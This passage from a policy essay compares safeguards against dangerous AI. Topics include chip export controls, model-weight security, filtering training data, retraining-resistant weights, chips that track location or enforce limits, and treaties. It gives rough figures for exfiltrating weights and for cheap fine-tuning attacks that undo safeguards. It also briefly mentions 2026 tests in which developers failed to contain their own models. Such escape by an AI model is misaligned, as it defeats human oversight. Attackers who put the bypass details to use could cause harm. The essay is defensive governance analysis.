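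A larger reversal followed in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more capable version of the H100, and began considering them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows such sales only if American customers have enough supply, an independent laboratory has tested the chips, and shipments to China are no more than half of those to American customers. Buyers must also keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. According to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*, former White House official Saif Khan argued that the rule would allow sales of about two million chips, as much computing power as a typical American frontier AI company owned, and doubted that officials could enforce the conditions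 on Chinese cloud companies.

Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, and that Nvidia stopped shipping them in November. A common objection to export controls is that they push China to develop its own chips, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes how Chinese firms stepped up that work after the first American restrictions in 2022. But Beijing continued to favour domestic chips after Washington relaxed the controls, so relaxing them again would probably do little to slow China's effort.

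On November 16, 2026, BIS tightened the controls again to deal with companies that rent foreign chips instead of importing them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another restricted country. If the data centre won't identify its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knows. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced controls on model weights.

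The limit on computing power is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the chip speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A training run as large as Kimi K2.5's would take them a little over seven months. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same chips could train an equally capable model a year later in about 75 days. The limit is therefore much more effective at keeping a Chinese company from training a frontier model on rented chips than from matching an older one.

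Smuggling also weakens the controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS, a research group, linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Paying informants out of fines should raise the chance of detection at little public expense.

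BIS can reverse its rules quickly because the law lets it skip the usual public consultation. Congress may soon put some of the controls into statute, which would be harder for a president to reverse. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported on December 4 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the package, and the ban might need renewing after only 18 months.

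### Keeping the weights secret

A developer that keeps its model's weights secret can refuse dangerous requests, suspend users and correct mistakes. To keep them secret, it has to stop intruders and its own employees from copying them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways someone might steal weights and five levels of protection, the highest of which should stop the most capable states.

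A company can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting outgoing traffic from the computers that hold them. If the weights take up a terabyte, an intruder who can send out a gigabyte a second can copy them in about 17 minutes. With a limit of a megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives guards much longer to notice. Answers to users are short enough to fit within the limit. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits along with more than 100 other security controls.

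Little public evidence shows how well these measures work, because companies have reasons to hide both their defences and their failures. The incidents in the summer of 2026 show that leading developers could fail to contain their own models during tests. This is a reason to doubt claims that their other defences are reliable, although the incidents do not show that anyone stole weights.

The main objection is that no company can keep out a determined foreign intelligence service indefinitely. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses this problem and distinguishes technical tasks, such as fixing known flaws in a computer system, from open-ended ones, such as dealing with disloyal employees. But even imperfect security is worthwhile, because most terrorist groups are much less capable than a major state. That security stops being useful if a state steals the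 weights and then publishes them or loses control of its copy.

### Filtering training data and resisting retraining

Some safeguards are meant to remain after a model's weights become public. A developer can remove hazardous text, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, before training. The model then never learns much of that material, whereas an ordinary model that refuses a question may still contain the answer.

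In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

The computing for that much retraining is nevertheless cheap. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the attack required about 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or 1.2 × 10^19, operations, which would cost less than $20 at the rental price used earlier. The protection therefore comes mainly from the difficulty of collecting enough hazardous text and knowing how to use it, and a well-informed group could overcome both.

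Anthropic's researchers found a smaller effect in another 2025 experiment. Filtering reduced a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the knowledge the test could detect. The model was small and had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is only weak evidence about frontier models.

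The most serious objection to filtering training data is that users can give a model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous facts supplied in the prompt, and a model with a search engine might find them itself. A more capable model might also work out some of what the developer removed. Filtering can still help against novices, who may not know what to look for. It is less promising for cyberattacks, which require the same programming skills as writing and repairing software.

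A developer can also try to make a model's weights resist retraining. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's attempts to restore a dangerous skill, then adjusts the weights to make those attempts fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version of this method withstood hundreds of retraining steps. But Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat such methods. Developers can prepare for a wider range of attacks, but after release they cannot update copies that other people hold, and attackers can keep trying new approaches.

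### Chips that report where they are

Export controls on AI chips would be easier to enforce if officials knew where the chips were. Timing a chip's replies to signals from trusted servers can help verify its location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. The chip also signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine cannot reply in its place.

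The Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia, an association member, privately told him it could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company never put this in writing.

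Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. On November 30 it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's servers reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, and that newer chips can also prove their identity cryptographically. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is only a sixth of the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong and fewer than a single frontier training run can need.

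Nvidia can track the chips of customers who agree to install its monitoring software, but a smuggler would not run it. Jacobs made this criticism of the earlier, optional version in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. A compulsory system has an advantage because a chip that stops reporting gives inspectors a reason to visit. Nvidia says it will also inspect customers' sites, but it has not announced any penalties for customers who refuse to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

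The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills that Congress may add to the defence package, would legally require some form of monitoring. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved it 42–0 in March, in a version that did not specifically require location tracking or remote shut-off. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that this version let the Commerce Department rely on "periodic" inspections and argues that operators could move smuggled chips before an expected visit. This criticism is fair, and nuclear inspectors reduce the same problem with short-notice visits.

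Location also does not show who is using a chip. A company in China can rent one in Malaysia without importing it, which is why BIS's November rule makes suppliers check a data centre's customers. Tracking systems and customer checks cover different ways of getting access to chips, so a company evading the controls may need to defeat only one of them.

### Chips that enforce limits

A more ambitious design would prevent a chip from doing some kinds of work. For example, the chip might need a digitally signed licence for a set amount of computation. When that allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the licensing body renewed the licence. Other designs would limit how many chips can work together, which would hinder large training runs while allowing ordinary use.

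These limits would keep working after a chip left the country, without anyone having to find it. They could also help rival states trust each other. Trager (2022) points out in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the United States shared its nuclear-lock technology with the Soviet Union, because both sides were safer if nobody could arm a weapon without permission.

No one seems to have demonstrated such limits publicly on a large number of data-centre chips. An earlier example is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card that halved its speed when it detected cryptocurrency mining, and within weeks the company accidentally removed the limit with one of its own test drivers. Designers could build much stronger protection into an expensive AI chip, but the owner would have physical possession of the chip for years and might have a government's resources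 for breaking the protection.

Foreign buyers also worry that whoever controls the limit could switch off their data centres. Nvidia left the ability to disable chips out of Fleet Intelligence, partly to avoid this fear. An international licensing body, or a limit that worked without any outside signal, might reassure some buyers. But any organisation holding the keys would be an attractive target, and a thief who obtained them could disable or unlock many chips at once.

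### Verified international limits

National laws do not bind a rival government's own AI projects. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare several international alternatives in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. A few states could keep advanced AI and stop others from acquiring it, roughly as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. All states could accept limits that inspectors check. Or one international organisation could control the most advanced systems, as some people proposed for nuclear technology in the 1940s.

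One strict proposal, a draft agreement by MIRI researchers from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At the rental price used earlier, a run at the limit would cost about $1.4 million. Sixteen H100s would take almost five years to complete it, so the monitoring threshold leaves some room for more efficient training methods. But 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as giant data centres.

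Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the most powerful states would accept such inspections. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and great powers have not accepted anything as intrusive for themselves. Unlike counting warheads, inspecting AI could also make a weapon useless, because many cyber weapons work only while they are secret. Inspectors might check the amount of computation without seeing the model, but they could not tell from that how dangerous the model was.

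Powerful states may also be unwilling to limit the technology at all. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Trager likewise writes that arms control generally does not happen when it "limits the power of the powerful". By December 2021, after eight years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments had found almost no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion. On this evidence, an agreement that lets leading states keep their AI while restricting everyone else is more likely than one that stops all states.

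The agreement would also have to last as AI became more valuable. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest discuss this problem for an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A government that would lose $200 billion in trade by breaking a promise, and gain $100 billion, has reason to keep it. If better AI raises the gain to $1 trillion, the same loss no longer deters the government. The government might also change its aims or lose office. Patell and Guest suggest that it could sometimes make the promise more believable by giving up the ability to break it. Chips with built-in limits might do this if both sides could check the design.

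Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by sabotage instead. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. This deterrence does not require a treaty, but governments must know what their rivals are building and judge when it has become dangerous. A mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest clear warnings, more openness about data centres, and sites far from cities. These measures would require some of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage was supposed to make unnecessary.

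### The options compared

The table gives rough judgements, because no one has tested most of these safeguards against a capable attacker.

| Option | Strength | Durability | Visibility of failure | Breadth | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws on developers | Moderate for companies with much to lose | Fixed FLOP thresholds miss more models each year | Good only if companies report honestly | Cover many harmless models | Legislators can amend them but cannot recall weights |
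| Voluntary commitments | Weak under competition | Last until the company changes its mind | Announced changes are public; quiet breaches may not be | Each company chooses | Easy to drop or restore |
| Chip export controls | Hinder large projects more than small ones | Vary with politics and Chinese production | Much smuggling stays hidden | Affect whole countries | Officials can restore them but not recover chips |
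| Secret weights | Good against most criminals, doubtful against top states | Need constant upkeep | A theft may go unnoticed | Limit outside research and adaptation | None after publication |
| Filtered training data | Moderate against novices | Weakens when users add the information | Tests may miss remaining knowledge | Removes some useful biology | The developer can restore the data |
| Weights that resist retraining | Unproven | May fail against the next attack | Private retraining is invisible | May block useful changes | No updates to downloaded copies |
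| Chips that report location | Good for cooperative owners | Depends on secure keys and few rival chips | Silence is a warning | Little effect on honest use, some loss of privacy | Software is easy to change, hardware is not |
| Chips that enforce limits | Potentially high | Unknown against long physical attack | A broken limit may be invisible | A fault could stop harmless work | Hard to add to chips already sold |
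| Verified treaty | High if major powers admit inspectors | Depends on continued political support | Expelling inspectors is public; secret sites are not | Very broad if limits are low | States can rejoin but may keep what they gained |

### Hardware, law or time

The best argument for relying mainly on hardware is that chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A safeguard built into these chips could apply in countries whose governments would never pass or enforce a suitable law. It could also stay in place when officials change their minds, as American officials repeatedly did about chip exports.

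However, hardware changes slowly. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip has a safeguard. After three years, only an eighth of the stock would lack it. But if methods improve threefold a year, those older chips could by then do work that would take 27 times as many chips today. The safeguard would cover most of the world's computing power, but the chips without it would be able to do more each year. Hardware controls also do little to stop someone who needs only a copy of an open-weight model and a few chips.

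Supporters of legal rules can point out that chip safeguards depend on law. Nvidia made its tracking software compulsory for some customers only when Congress was close to requiring monitoring, and new management could reverse that decision. Laws can also set requirements based on a model's abilities, make developers report accidents and allow exceptions for useful research. A chip cannot distinguish between a biology model designing a vaccine and one designing a weapon. But laws have limited reach, and a fine in California would do little to deter a foreign military laboratory or a terrorist with a downloaded model.

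A third approach is to use the current scarcity of chips to gain time for better laws. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may write the wrong rules if they regulate a technology before they understand it, but if they wait, people who are harder to regulate may already have it. Export controls and securing model weights could lengthen the period in which governments know enough to act while only a few companies have the most dangerous models.

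Lawmakers may have less time than they are used to. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. In less time than that, the compute needed to train a model with a frontier capability can fall below a fixed FLOP threshold, or the capability can reach open-weight models. Lawmakers would therefore have to write rules before a dangerous capability appeared, with thresholds and tests that regulators could update without a new statute.

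Chinese companies can also use the time gained by American export controls to improve their own chips, which would weaken the controls. The approach makes most sense if governments use that time to prepare measures that will still work when chips are plentiful, such as screening DNA orders and repairing vulnerable software, rather than only arguing about the next export rule.
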